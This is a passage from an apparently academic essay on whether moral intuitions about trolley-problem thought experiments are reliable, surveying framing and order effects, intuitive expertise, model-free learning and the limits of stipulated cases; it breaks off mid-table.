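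The philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as the other academics. Those who claimed expertise on the trolley problem, or said they had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment, were no less affected than their colleagues. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases as equally bad when Switch came first, and 56 per cent when it came second. In a version of the disease problem, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the problem described the outcomes as deaths, and 32 per cent when it described them as people being saved. The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 per cent.

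Another psychologist, David Mandel, has suggested that such choices may be reasonable because readers might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, which makes the certain programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that this reading should influence people just as strongly in a second problem. But the preference for one option weakened in the second problem, which always used the opposite wording. They also thought that experts would know the numbers were exact.

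The evidence that order affects general principles is more mixed. In 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers who had judged Switch-type cases first endorsed the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The figure was 46 per cent for those who had seen the opposite order, although both groups had judged the same cases. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An order effect on verdicts therefore doesn't always extend to the principles philosophers accept.

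In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a preregistered study, Horvath and Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five biases. In one story, a man on a pier can make a loud noise to divert a shark from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do so when the question mentioned the five swimmers instead of the fisherman. Ethicists showed no significant effect in this story, but the wording of a disease-type problem did influence them. Across all five stories, the effect was somewhat smaller for ethicists than for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that ethicists may resist some biases, but that only experiments can show which ones.

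Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich asked people whether a traveller who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them has a duty to do so. Among non-philosophers, 19 per cent said yes when the story called the traveller "you", and 53 per cent when it called him "Jim". Among philosophers the difference ran the other way, with 36 per cent for "you" and 9 per cent for "Jim". Horvath and Wiegmann tested this kind of effect in a larger sample and think that it probably doesn't exist. Demaree-Cotton doubts that it would be a bias even if it did, since readers know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's.

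### How much error framing effects imply

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to justify belief without independent support. Demaree-Cotton replies that he never worked out how often framing changes people's verdicts, and she tries to do so from the published percentages.

One of Demaree-Cotton's examples comes from an experiment by Haidt and Jonathan Baron, in which a man called Nick lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. Among people who first read the version where the buyer was a stranger, 88 per cent rated lying to a friend as worse, compared with 66 per cent of those who read the version with the friend first. From this difference of 22 percentage points, Demaree-Cotton infers that the order determined the verdict for 22 per cent of people and made no difference for the other 78 per cent. Across the significant effects in her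 table, an average of 80 per cent of verdicts would have stayed the same. She calls this 80 per cent reliability and suggests that it is enough for a belief to be justified until something counts against it.

A verdict that stays the same across frames can still be wrong. Suppose 100 people each read a case in one of two frames and judge whether an act is permissible, and 20 of them would give the opposite answer in the other frame. Assume that the two frames are equally common and that the question has one correct answer. The 20 who switch are right in one frame and wrong in the other, so on average they give 10 correct answers. The other 80 answer the same way in both frames. The group's reliability can therefore range from 10 per cent, if those 80 are all wrong, to 90 per cent, if they are all right.

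If framing changes the verdicts of a given percentage of people, reliability is between half that percentage and 100 per cent minus that half. If framing changes nobody's verdict, reliability can be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent.

This calculation makes Demaree-Cotton's reply to Sinnott-Armstrong stronger than her own figures imply. He had suggested that a belief is not justified if its chance of being false is as high as 45 per cent. A frame that changes 20 per cent of verdicts proves only that the error rate is at least 10 per cent, and framing alone would have to change 90 per cent of them to prove a rate of 45 per cent. But the 20 per cent figure is no evidence that the remaining verdicts are true, so it can't establish the other half of her argument, that intuitions are 80 per cent reliable.

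McDonald and colleagues find a different fault in her method. Most experiments show each frame to a different group, so they measure only the net change in verdicts. If 30 people in 100 would switch from yes to no and 10 from no to yes, the groups would differ by 20 points even though 40 people were susceptible. The highest possible reliability would then be 80 per cent, not the 90 per cent implied by the 20-point difference. To avoid this problem, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested the same people in both frames in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021). They concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

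Disagreement among people who read the same frame lowers the limit further. If lying to a friend is worse, 88 per cent of Haidt and Baron's participants were right in one order and 66 per cent in the other, an average of 77 per cent. If it is not, the average is 23 per cent. The same calculation for the philosophers who compared Switch and Footbridge in 2012 gives about 64 per cent at best. Much of that shortfall comes from ordinary disagreement between philosophers, which would remain if every survey used the same order.

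People also contradict themselves when the presentation hardly changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, changing only the characters' names. On average, 14 per cent of verdicts moved from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, with 8 per cent doing so for Transplant and 10 per cent for Footbridge. One verdict in each contradictory pair must be false, so at least 7 per cent of all the verdicts were false. Few of these reversals look like considered changes of mind. In a third round, people who had changed a verdict were more likely than others to change it again, and only about a fifth of the reversals came from people who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds.

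Demaree-Cotton adds that experimenters have mostly tested hard dilemmas on which people have no settled view, and she expects verdicts about everyday wrongs to be steadier. This is plausible, and it would support someone's certainty that torturing a child is wrong. But verdicts about Switch are among the least stable, so her point doesn't support using them as evidence.

### Machery's challenge and Kauppinen's defence

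In *Common sense is not a good guide to reality*, the philosopher Edouard Machery notes that philosophers use trolley cases to find out what is actually right and wrong, although people's answers depend on the order in which they read the cases. Because of results like these, he argued in a 2017 book that philosophers should suspend judgement about thought experiments of this kind, even if that leaves many traditional questions unanswered.

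Machery thinks that philosophers' cases have features that make moral judgement unreliable. The cases are unusual, and they separate things that normally go together. In Footbridge, for example, an act of violence saves lives overall. Readers also struggle to ignore incidental details, such as the trolley itself. Machery does not doubt everyday moral judgements, such as the judgement that attacking civilians with chemical weapons is wrong.

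Kauppinen accepts that these explanations are plausible but denies that the experiments show how well philosophers judge cases in their own work. Thomson used Switch to test the principle that killing one person is always worse than letting five die. A reader who has this principle in mind, and knows the everyday cases that make it attractive, can tell which details of the story matter. Survey respondents have no such guidance and little reason to answer carefully. Kauppinen therefore expects philosophers to show their expertise only when they consider a case in its theoretical context.

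The 2015 experiment does not refute him, because its participants were asked to reflect but were given no theoretical question to reflect on. But he has not shown that context removes the effects. He doubts that anyone can test expertise with cases except by relying on their own judgement of other people's judgements, which can't reassure someone who suspects that the whole profession shares a fault. He also reports a difficulty raised by the philosopher Regina Rini, which is that philosophers immersed in a debate often have a position to defend, so the conditions that help them judge a case well may also bias them.

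Kauppinen argues that order effects occur because the order of cases affects which moral reasons people notice most. On his account, reading Footbridge first draws attention to the reason not to harm people against their will, and readers then give that reason too much weight in Switch, where it also applies. In his view, people respond to genuine reasons and misjudge only their relative importance. He thinks philosophers can correct the mistake by comparing each case with several others.

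Comparing cases can also change people's verdicts. *Moral preference reversals* reports six experiments, with 719 participants, that compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the acts separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they saw both together. Seeing both acts may have helped people appreciate the number of lives saved, or it may have distracted them from how the victim died. The reversal doesn't show which ranking is correct, so a philosopher who compares cases still has to argue for one ranking over the other.

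Another part of the defence is that philosophers can give weak intuitions little weight, and Kauppinen cites experiments in which people's more confident verdicts shifted less. Jeff McMahan, for example, declined to rest his theory of self-defence on a case in which a pedestrian kills a careful driver who is about to hit her by accident, because most people's intuitions about it are weak or doubtful. But strength is an imperfect guide. Kauppinen calls the intuition against pushing the man in Footbridge robust, yet the ethicists' acceptance of pushing him rose from 32 to 55 per cent after they had read the six-option case. He thinks pushing was popular in the six-option case because another option was to drop two people, which makes pushing one look good by comparison, and he recommends that ethicists not form intuitions about such complicated cases.

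Kauppinen also relies on criticism from colleagues. A philosopher who condemned turning the trolley only because she had read Footbridge first would soon meet colleagues who had not and who would ask for her reasons. Such criticism is a good safeguard against errors that differ between philosophers, but a weaker one against errors that most of them share. Order effects could be shared in this way, because introductions to the trolley problem usually present Switch before Footbridge.

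## Whether intuitions are reliable only about familiar situations

Kagan may be justified in setting aside intuitions about trolley cases without rejecting moral intuitions in general, because people lack practice with such cases. If people learn good moral judgement through experience, they could judge broken promises well but runaway trolleys poorly, just as a good driver may be unable to land an aeroplane.

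### How experience can make an intuition trustworthy

The psychologist Gary Klein tells of two nurses in an intensive care unit for newborn babies. The less experienced nurse was looking after a premature girl who seemed stable, although she was a little lethargic and her temperature had fallen slightly. A more experienced colleague thought that the baby "just looked funny". The baby's skin was mottled and her belly was rounded. The colleague warned the doctor that the baby was in serious trouble. The baby was developing an infection that would probably have killed her without immediate treatment.

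In *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, Allman and Woodward (2008) attribute this skill to learning from feedback. The experienced nurse had seen many babies, judged whether each one was ill, and then found out from tests whether she was right. Her judgement improved even though she may not have been able to say which signs she was using.

Allman and Woodward also describe a gambling experiment in which people draw cards from several decks. Some decks lose money overall despite occasional large wins. Most people begin to avoid these decks before they can explain why, and electrical changes in their skin reveal an aversion even earlier. Patients with damage to a region of the frontal lobe that helps process emotion do not show these changes. They keep drawing from the bad decks, sometimes even after they realise they are losing money. A gut feeling can therefore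 reflect something a person has learned but cannot yet put into words.

Klein later wrote a paper with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career on experiments that exposed intuitive errors. They expected to disagree and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that the likely quality of an intuitive judgement depends on two conditions:

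1. the environment is regular enough to be predictable;
2. the person has had an opportunity to learn its regularities.

Intensive care for newborns meets both conditions. In one study, nurses detected infections before blood tests came back positive. Researchers interviewed the nurses and identified many of the signs they used. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Chess also meets both conditions. Strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn the patterns they rely on, and a master may know 50,000 to 100,000 of them.

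Clinical psychologists have done much worse when predicting, for example, whether a patient will become violent. In about 20 early studies of such forecasts, simple statistical formulas beat the human judges almost every time. The judges' confidence did not indicate how accurate they were. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Similarly, the strength of an intuition about Footbridge is not evidence that the intuition is based on relevant experience.

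Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus that expertise develops only under specifiable conditions, and they credit the psychologist Robin Hogarth with helping to establish it. Hogarth called an environment "kind" if it gives people accurate feedback and "wicked" if the feedback misleads them. His best-known example is a doctor who felt patients' tongues to predict which would develop typhoid. The doctor's extensive experience seemed to confirm his skill, but his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease with his unwashed hands.

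### Moral intuitions as products of learning

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that people can develop moral intuitions much as the nurse developed her eye for infection. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) cites neuroscience research suggesting that the emotional system learns flexibly, whereas many psychologists had traced moral intuitions to automatic emotional responses. He imagines a lawyer defending a man accused of murder. She has strong evidence but senses that she is failing to reach the jury. The feeling grows until she drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins the case. She is relying on years of experience with people, although at first she can't say what it has taught her.

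Allman and Woodward apply the same idea to torture. They would give more weight to the intuitions of John McCain, the American senator who was tortured in Vietnam, than to those of Vice-President Dick Cheney. They also count indirect experience. Most of the founders of the United States had not been tortured, but they knew about governments that practised torture and could see the results.

Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, agrees that people learn many of their moral intuitions, and he uses this to explain why they should distrust those intuitions in unusual cases. Learning produces good intuitions only if the learner's examples are similar enough to the cases she will later judge. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly at ice fishing in Manitoba. The feedback she gets must also match the right values. An instructor who praises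 only fish that sell for a high price will not teach anyone to fish sustainably.

Railton's lawyer seems to meet both requirements, but Greene points out that her skill is in reading people, which is useful for bad ends as well as good ones. He imagines a prosecutor who reads the jury even better than she does, subtly stirs up its racial prejudice, and gets an innocent man convicted. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to Railton and to Allman and Woodward, argues that even if sophisticated learning produces our intuitions, a philosopher who uses one in an argument still has to give a reason for trusting it.

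### The rat and the lever

Greene supports his doubts with a rat experiment that he takes from Cushman. Researchers train a hungry rat in a box to press a lever for food. They then take the rat out, feed it until it loses interest in food, and put it straight back. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing the lever again, although it no longer wants the food.

Psychologists explain this by distinguishing two ways of learning. In model-based learning, an animal learns what each action leads to. A rat that pressed the lever because it had learned that this produces food would stop once it was full. In model-free learning, each reward strengthens the animal's tendency to repeat the action in that situation. The rat ends up with an urge to press whenever it is in the box. Because this urge doesn't depend on expecting food, it remains even when the rat is full and has no reason to press.

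Model-free learning takes little computation, because an animal that relies on it doesn't have to work out the consequences of each action. It works well as long as the world stays the same. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, gives a human example of its limits. A man going to the cellar to replace a dead light bulb flips the switch at the top of the stairs. He knows the bulb is dead, but flipping the switch has always worked before.

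In 2013 Cushman and the psychologist Molly Crockett independently proposed that learning of this kind also shapes moral judgement. On their account of Footbridge, people learn from childhood, through their own experience and other people's, that violence hurts its victims and brings punishment on those who commit it. They come to feel an aversion to violent acts themselves, apart from any calculation of the results, and they feel it when they imagine pushing the man off the bridge. The stipulation that pushing him will save five lives does not remove the aversion, just as a full stomach does not remove the rat's urge to press.

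In a laboratory study by Cushman and his colleagues, people similarly disliked pulling the trigger of a fake gun pointed at an experimenter's face, although they knew it was harmless. On the same account, most people have no bad experiences with railway switches, so they feel no comparable aversion in Switch and judge by the number of lives saved. This could also explain why more people accept dropping the man through a trapdoor than pushing him.

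Greene concludes that Footbridge involves a kind of act that almost always makes things worse but is stipulated to make them better this time. Our intuition gives the right answer about ordinary violence, but the philosopher is asking about an exception.

Railton doubts that habit explains the whole pattern. If people object to using their own muscles to push someone to his death, they should object whenever an agent does this and object less when nobody uses force. Railton devised three cases to test this and tried them informally on students in his ethics classes. In Bus, the agent and a large man are getting off a bus when a suicide bomber runs towards the door. The agent can push the large man into the bomber, so that the bomb kills those two instead of the bomber and five passengers. In Beckon, the agent can stop a trolley by beckoning to a man who can't see it coming, so that he steps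 onto the track. In Wave, the agent can wave five workers off the track, but a sixth will see the gesture and step in front of the trolley. Between 33 and 45 students answered each question.

| Case | What the agent would do | Students who said the agent should do it | Students who would trust a friend less for doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Turn the trolley onto one person | 85% | 18% |
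| Footbridge | Push a man into the trolley's path | 41% | 78% |
| Bus | Push a man into a suicide bomber | 70% | 20% |
| Beckon | Lure a man onto the track with a gesture | 42% | 79% |
| Wave | Wave five people to safety, which draws a sixth onto the track | 87% | 13% |

Most students accepted the push in Bus and rejected the gesture in Beckon, so an aversion to muscular force cannot explain their answers by itself. An aversion to the gesture doesn't explain Beckon either, because Wave involves almost the same movement. Railton suggests that students were judging what kind of person could bring himself to act in each way. Although 41 per cent had said the man in Footbridge should be pushed, no student said that a friend who pushed him would gain their trust. Railton also cites several experiments in which people who favoured pushing tended to score higher on psychopathy scales.

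These were small class polls, and Bus differs from Footbridge in many ways. For instance, the students may have seen pushing the man as part of a society's defence against terrorism. Greene replies that our feelings may respond to features nobody has identified, but that they still depend on past experience and will mislead us when that experience is unrepresentative. This reply preserves his main claim, but if people have learned to respond to betrayal and callousness as well as to pushing, their experience may be more relevant to Footbridge than the comparison with the rat suggests.

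Railton's explanation doesn't establish that pushing is wrong. Someone could rightly distrust a person who finds it easy to push a man off a bridge and still think the act would be right on this one occasion. By the end of one recent term, 56 per cent of Railton's students said the agent should push.

Railton also finds it puzzling that the aversion persists. A man whose cellar light stays broken for weeks will eventually stop reaching for the switch, yet philosophers who have thought about Footbridge for years still find pushing someone disturbing. One possible explanation is that the man sees the switch fail each time he tries it, while the philosophers only imagine the push and so get no new feedback from seeing it save five people.

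### Rules of thumb and everyday physics

Other researchers reach a similar conclusion by comparing moral intuitions with heuristics, mental rules of thumb that usually work well but sometimes cause predictable errors. *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?*, Voorhoeve's (2009) conversation with Kahneman, gives the example that people often judge how probable a description of someone is by how typical it sounds. Typicality is usually a good guide to probability, but relying on it can produce errors like the one about Lenman and his country walks.

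The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2005 that people rely on rules of thumb in moral judgment. A rule such as "do not knowingly cause a death" serves us well almost all the time, so we come to treat it as a basic moral truth and apply it even where the reasons for it are absent. Sunstein concluded that intuitions about exotic cases are especially unlikely to be reliable. Philosophers who think that killing is wrong for reasons beyond its usual consequences will reply that the rule is a moral truth and that applying it in such cases is not a mistake. Sunstein's argument is therefore strongest where people can agree on a rule's purpose and see that following the rule defeats it.

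Physics offers a clearer example, because independent tests can show where intuition fails. A ball that shoots out of a spiral tube lying flat on a table travels in a straight line, but many people expect it to keep curving. According to the lecture notes *Tentative Resolution*, people seem to predict motion as if each object carried an inner push, or impetus, that keeps it moving as before. This theory is false, but it is quick to apply and accurate enough for many everyday movements. Learning the correct theory does not remove the tendency. When a moving object disappears from a screen, even people who know physics misremember where it vanished, in the way the impetus theory predicts.

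*Tentative Resolution* suggests that moral intuitions have similar limits. They are probably reliable about situations that came up often in human evolution, such as sharing food in small groups, but less so about choices to harm one person to save others, which were probably rare. On this view, relying on intuition for a general theory of justice would be like relying on everyday physical intuition to land a robot on a comet, and decisions about how a machine should act are at least as new.

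The comparison with physical intuition supports caution about moral intuitions in unfamiliar cases, but it assumes that morality, like physics, has facts that could differ greatly from how things seem to everybody. It also can't show where moral intuition becomes unreliable, because physicists found the limits of physical intuition by observing how objects move, and the comparison provides no similar test for morality.

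### The argument from unfamiliarity

*Greene contra Ethics*, another set of lecture notes, reconstructs an argument from an article that Greene published in 2014. Its main steps are these:

1. Fast judgements are unreliable in unfamiliar situations.
2. Philosophers' verdicts on particular cases rest on fast judgements.
3. The cases that philosophers consider are unfamiliar situations.
4. So these verdicts are poor evidence about what is right.

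Greene calls a problem unfamiliar if we have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience" of problems like it. Berker's objection to Greene's earlier argument does not apply to this one, which does not require anyone to decide which features of a case are morally irrelevant. The argument also gives Kagan what he needs, because a person to whom pushing seems wrong may start with some justification for believing that it is wrong, but loses it when she learns that intuitions about cases of this kind are unreliable. Her intuitions about familiar cases still give her justification for her beliefs about those cases.

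The argument may undermine more intuitions than Kagan intends. The pessimistic solution to the trolley problem rejects intuitions about cases because of a general intuition that there is no morally important difference between Switch and Footbridge. *Greene contra Ethics* notes that the argument extends easily to intuitions about principles. Greene would disagree, because he thinks a general belief, such as that it is better for more people to be happy, concerns the value of a goal rather than a type of action, and so is not a product of habit. But a belief that is not a product of habit can still be unreliable. Allman and Woodward suspect that experience shapes intuitions about general principles less than intuitions about cases, so if experience is what makes an intuition trustworthy, general intuitions need some other support.

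Fast judgements about unfamiliar situations can still be correct. A child who has never seen a cartoon can predict roughly where a cartoon ball will land, because the ball moves much like a real one. Errors become likely when a new situation breaks a regularity that the judgement depends on. The Footbridge case does this because it is set up so that an act of lethal violence has the best results.

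If "inadequate" experience in Greene's definition of unfamiliarity means too little experience to make our judgements reliable, then fast judgements are by definition unreliable in unfamiliar situations. The strangeness of Footbridge therefore does not establish that it is unfamiliar, and one has to show separately that our experience has not prepared us for it. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, also criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity.

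Allman and Woodward give a reason for doubt that does not depend on the exact definition. They consider a story in which a captured terrorist will reveal the location of a bomb if and only if his captors torture him, and in which nobody will use torture again where it is unjustified. Suppose that real torture rarely produces the truth and tends to spread once a government permits it. People whose intuitions reflect these facts may react to the story as they would to real torture, in which case the story adds nothing to what we can learn from real examples. If the special details do change their reaction, the change is not based on experience of similar cases. Knowing the details does not help them much, because they cannot see how their intuitions work and so cannot tell whether they have adjusted them correctly.

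**The role of fast judgements in philosophers' verdicts.** Voorhoeve objects that philosophers use considered judgements, which they reach by reflecting on a case and on their reasons. Kamm told him that she imagines a situation vividly until she sees what she should do, and then looks for the factor driving her judgement. Kahneman answers that the reason she finds may not be what caused the judgement. In one experiment, people decided how much compensation to award a man who was shot during a robbery. The median award was $100,000 higher when he had gone to an unfamiliar shop because his usual one was closed. Other people said this detail should make no difference.

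Voorhoeve replies that philosophers also check a proposed reason against other cases. This guards against explanations that fit only one story, but each of the other cases also requires an intuition. Greene adds that careful thought does not reliably remove bad intuitions unless the thinker has some idea of how they go wrong. Otherwise, the thinker may only reach a compromise between good intuitions and bad ones.

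A philosopher can avoid relying on fast judgements by deducing her verdict from a principle, such as Kleingeld's prohibition on using people without their consent, but that verdict cannot then support the principle. When philosophers use a verdict on a case like Footbridge to test a principle, the verdict usually comes from an immediate impression.

### Familiar parts in a strange case

The claim that philosophers' cases are unfamiliar is the easiest to dispute. Almost nobody has stood on a bridge above a runaway trolley, as in Footbridge, but *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* points out that most people have experience of trust and betrayal, using others and being used, and having no good option. Perhaps Footbridge combines familiar parts in a strange way, and people can judge it much as a cook can often guess from the ingredients whether a new dish will be good.

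Railton's polls lend this some support. His students had presumably never beckoned anyone into the path of a trolley, but they would have known what it is like to trust someone's friendly gesture. They seem to have applied that knowledge sensibly when they lost trust in the person who beckons.

To rely on this defence, a philosopher would have to identify all the important parts of the case, show that each is familiar, and show that combining them introduces nothing new. The last step is the hardest for Footbridge. We have learned about violence and betrayal in situations where they usually do more harm than good, but the case combines them with a guaranteed rescue. From that experience, we may judge accurately that there is something bad about using the man, but we are much less likely to judge accurately whether that badness outweighs five lives.

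The argument from unfamiliarity is also stronger against some cases than others. Transplant involves a doctor, a check-up and a patient who has refused consent. Patients everywhere depend on doctors not to harm them for others' benefit, and many readers can draw on their own experience of this trust to judge a surgeon who breaks it. They have no comparable experience to draw on for Switch, which involves turning a vehicle from one group of people to another.

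A case can be unfamiliar without looking strange. Rawls objected to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise overall happiness, because it could justify slavery if slavery made people happier overall. Greene asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half their life in return for owning one for the other half. If hardly anyone would, then a world where slavery maximises happiness is very unlike ours, and "slavery" there must mean something very different. Readers who picture real slavery are therefore not judging the case Rawls described.

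Greene thinks trolley cases are bad moral guides because they separate things that normally go together. He still thinks they are useful, because this separation lets scientists find out which mental processes produce our judgements.

### The comparison with grammar

Unfamiliarity would matter less if moral judgement resembled our sense of grammar. A fluent speaker can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if nobody has said it before. Some researchers, including Mikhail, have proposed that people are born with a "universal moral grammar". They were impressed that people in many cultures judge Footbridge more harshly than Switch without being taught to, and that few can explain why.

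Defenders of case intuitions have another reason to like the comparison. English speakers' competence settles what the grammar of English is, so linguists could not discover that all speakers are systematically wrong about it, the way physicists can discover that everyone's expectations about a ball are wrong. If moral competence settled what is right in the same way, an intuition about a bizarre case could be as authoritative as one about an everyday promise.

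Greene thinks the evidence counts against a single inborn moral system and favours separate processes whose results can conflict. He also observes that a sense of grammar is inflexible. If a new construction suddenly became correct in English, it would still sound wrong to existing speakers. Moral intuitions might be just as slow to adapt to a new kind of situation, even if they came from an unconscious set of rules rather than habit.

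*Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* argues that a philosopher who accepts the comparison with linguistics faces a different problem. Linguists increasingly recognise that they need careful experiments, rather than the judgements of a few experts, to find out what speakers' competence is. By the same reasoning, a philosopher could not use her own verdict on a trolley case to establish a moral truth unless experiments supported it.

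The comparison with grammar also makes it hard to criticize a community's morals. French grammar is no more correct than English grammar. If moral truth depended on a community's competence, as grammar does, a community that accepted slavery would be following a different moral grammar and making no mistake. Most people who rely on moral intuitions would reject this conclusion, and so admit that a whole community's intuitions can be wrong.

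### Feedback and familiar injustice

A nurse can check her intuition about a patient against a blood test, but moral judgements have no equivalent test, so it is not obvious what a person learns when her moral intuitions change with experience.

Allman and Woodward answer that supporters of rival theories agree on some features of good moral decisions, such as anticipating how people will react and noticing when an action will humiliate someone. People get feedback about such things. If a manager jokes about an employee's mistake in front of colleagues, she may see from his face that she has humiliated him, and she can learn to anticipate that reaction next time.

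This feedback is about morally relevant facts, and it leaves open how much each fact matters. Someone may accurately predict that a punishment will humiliate a prisoner and still be wrong about whether it is justified. The distinction is especially important for trolley cases, because the author has already told the reader whether the man's body will stop the trolley and how many people will die. The reader only has to decide how to weigh one consideration against another, and ordinary experience gives the least feedback about that.

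Railton thinks empathy can provide some of it. When we imagine or witness another person's pain, we feel something of how bad it is, and this gives us a reason to care that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Children between 12 and 16 months old try to help people in distress without any reward. Some children in families that eat meat become vegetarian from about the age of six, having learned something that their families did not teach them. They are more likely than children from vegetarian families to cite the suffering of animals.

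Much moral feedback does come from other people's approval, though. Greene thinks this approval trains us well for everyday life within a group, where most people have an interest in discouraging theft and broken promises, but much less well for disagreements between groups, since each group rewards its members for sharing its views. He compares this to a rat whose favourite food contains a slow, tasteless poison. The rat's world is stable and it has eaten the food many times, but each meal rewards it for doing something that will kill it.

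Familiarity with a practice is not enough to make moral intuitions about it reliable. For centuries, many slave owners found slavery acceptable despite their daily experience of it. The feedback they received included profits and the respect of their neighbours, and it failed to correct their view. Greene notes that when the early utilitarians opposed slavery, they had to argue against firmly held moral convictions.

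The people these owners enslaved knew the practice at least as well, and their position made its harms impossible to miss. This suggests that even extensive moral experience can be unrepresentative. Railton describes the same problem in prejudice today. Children are born into a particular place in society and learn from the people and events they happen to encounter. By about age six, many have absorbed their society's prejudices, and children from a stigmatised group often share the prejudice against their own group.

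A better sample can sometimes correct the error. As more gay people came out, heterosexual people discovered they had gay friends, relatives and colleagues. Hostile attitudes that had lasted for centuries then weakened within a few decades. Greene suggests the change was so fast because gay children are born into every kind of family, including hostile ones. By contrast, white parents with strong racial prejudices do not unexpectedly find that they have a black child.

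People can also look for signs that an intuition is misleading them. Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, argues that someone with unreliable emotions can still form reliable moral beliefs if she learns to notice warning signs, such as unease about her own reaction or disapproval from others. This is hard, because a bad judgement can feel exactly like a good one, as Kahneman's experience with officer candidates shows. Warnings from other people also depend on who those people are. A slave owner who listened only to other owners would have heard few objections and missed those of the people he enslaved, who were best placed to correct him.

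## What an abstract case leaves out and what readers put back

Slave owners misjudged a practice they knew in detail. Readers of a thought experiment have a different handicap, because they know only the few facts its author stipulated. Footbridge is both unfamiliar and short on detail, but these are separate features. "A friend asks whether you like her fiancé, and you don't. May you lie?" describes an ordinary situation in almost no detail, while a long novel about settlers on Mars describes a strange one in great detail.

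In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues describe even barer cases. In one, a man called Harry has a plan that will save two people from a terrorist attack but requires the death of a bystander, and readers are not told what the plan is. When the researchers replaced stories of this kind with a concrete one about shooting down a missile, people were more willing to sacrifice the smaller number, although the numbers of lives were the same. The stories also seem to differ in whether the deaths are a means or a side effect, so the added detail may not explain the whole change.

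Adding detail to a case does not always change what people choose. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including one on driving decisions that compared text with a naturalistic three-dimensional scene. In that study, the level of abstraction had little effect on people's choices.

### Jim and the captain

Thought experiments usually leave out uncertainty about what will happen, options beyond those listed, the history of the people involved, and the ways others might react. The British philosopher Bernard Williams published a case in 1973 that leaves out nearly all of this. Jim, a botanist abroad, meets a captain who is about to kill twenty captives. The captain will release nineteen of them if Jim kills one himself, but will kill all twenty if Jim refuses.

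Allman and Woodward point out that a real Jim would have to doubt the captain's promise, since the captain is willing to murder twenty people. He would also have to ask why the captain wants him involved. The captain might intend to blackmail him or draw him into further crimes, and might come back for more villagers the following week. Allman and Woodward call a decision "strategic" when other people will respond to what the agent does, and "parametric" when the agent can treat their behaviour as fixed. Williams's stipulations turn Jim's strategic decision into a parametric one.

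Even for someone who cares only about the number of deaths, whether Jim should shoot depends on how likely the captain is to do what he says. Suppose he keeps his promise with probability *p* and otherwise kills the remaining nineteen. Suppose also he carries out his threat with probability *q* and otherwise spares everyone. The expected number of deaths is then 20 − 19*p* if Jim shoots and 20*q* if he refuses. Williams in effect sets both probabilities at 1, so shooting leads to one death instead of twenty. But if there is an even chance that the captain is bluffing, refusing leads to ten expected deaths, and shooting leads to fewer only if *p* is above 10/19, or about 53 per cent.

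Williams had a reason to remove these doubts. Stoner and Swartwood (2025), in *In Defense of the Trolley Method*, read him as attacking the belief that moral thinking is a simple calculation from an agent's options. Readers find Jim's decision hard even though shooting would plainly leave fewer people dead. If they could also doubt the captain, a defender of calculation could attribute their hesitation to ordinary caution about the odds. Stipulating certainty rules out this explanation, but only for readers who accept the stipulation.

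Allman and Woodward would prefer philosophers to study real people who collaborated with killers or refused to, and to ask what usually happened next. A real Jim would learn more from such a study than from Williams's story. But real examples differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affects a verdict. Kamm therefore compares cases that differ in only one respect. To find out whether distance affects the duty to rescue, she imagines that she can pay to save children who are drowning nearby, while other possible rescuers do nothing. She then imagines the same case with the children far away, and has the intuition that her duty is weaker.

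Allman and Woodward reply that telling ourselves two cases are otherwise equal does not make us respond to them as equal. In ordinary life, distant children are usually harder to help, and a reader's experience of this may still affect her response without her noticing.

### Readers who do not believe the stipulations

Psychologists have measured how far people accept what a case stipulates. Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, gave 401 people one of two stories. In the car story, a truck driver can either hit a car, sending it off a cliff with five people inside, or turn and hit a passer-by. In the hostage story, which resembles Jim's, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent man off a cliff. Participants read exactly who would live and who would die after each choice, then estimated how probable each outcome was.

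Anyone who accepted the story would have answered 100 per cent every time. The average estimates, worked out from Shou and Song's statistical model, were much lower:

| Outcome that the story presented as certain | Car story | Hostage story |
|---|---|---|
| The five survive if the participant kills the one | 74% | 40% |
| The one dies if the participant kills him | 80% | 86% |
| The five die if the participant does nothing | 74% | 68% |
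| The one survives if the participant does nothing | 62% | 40% |

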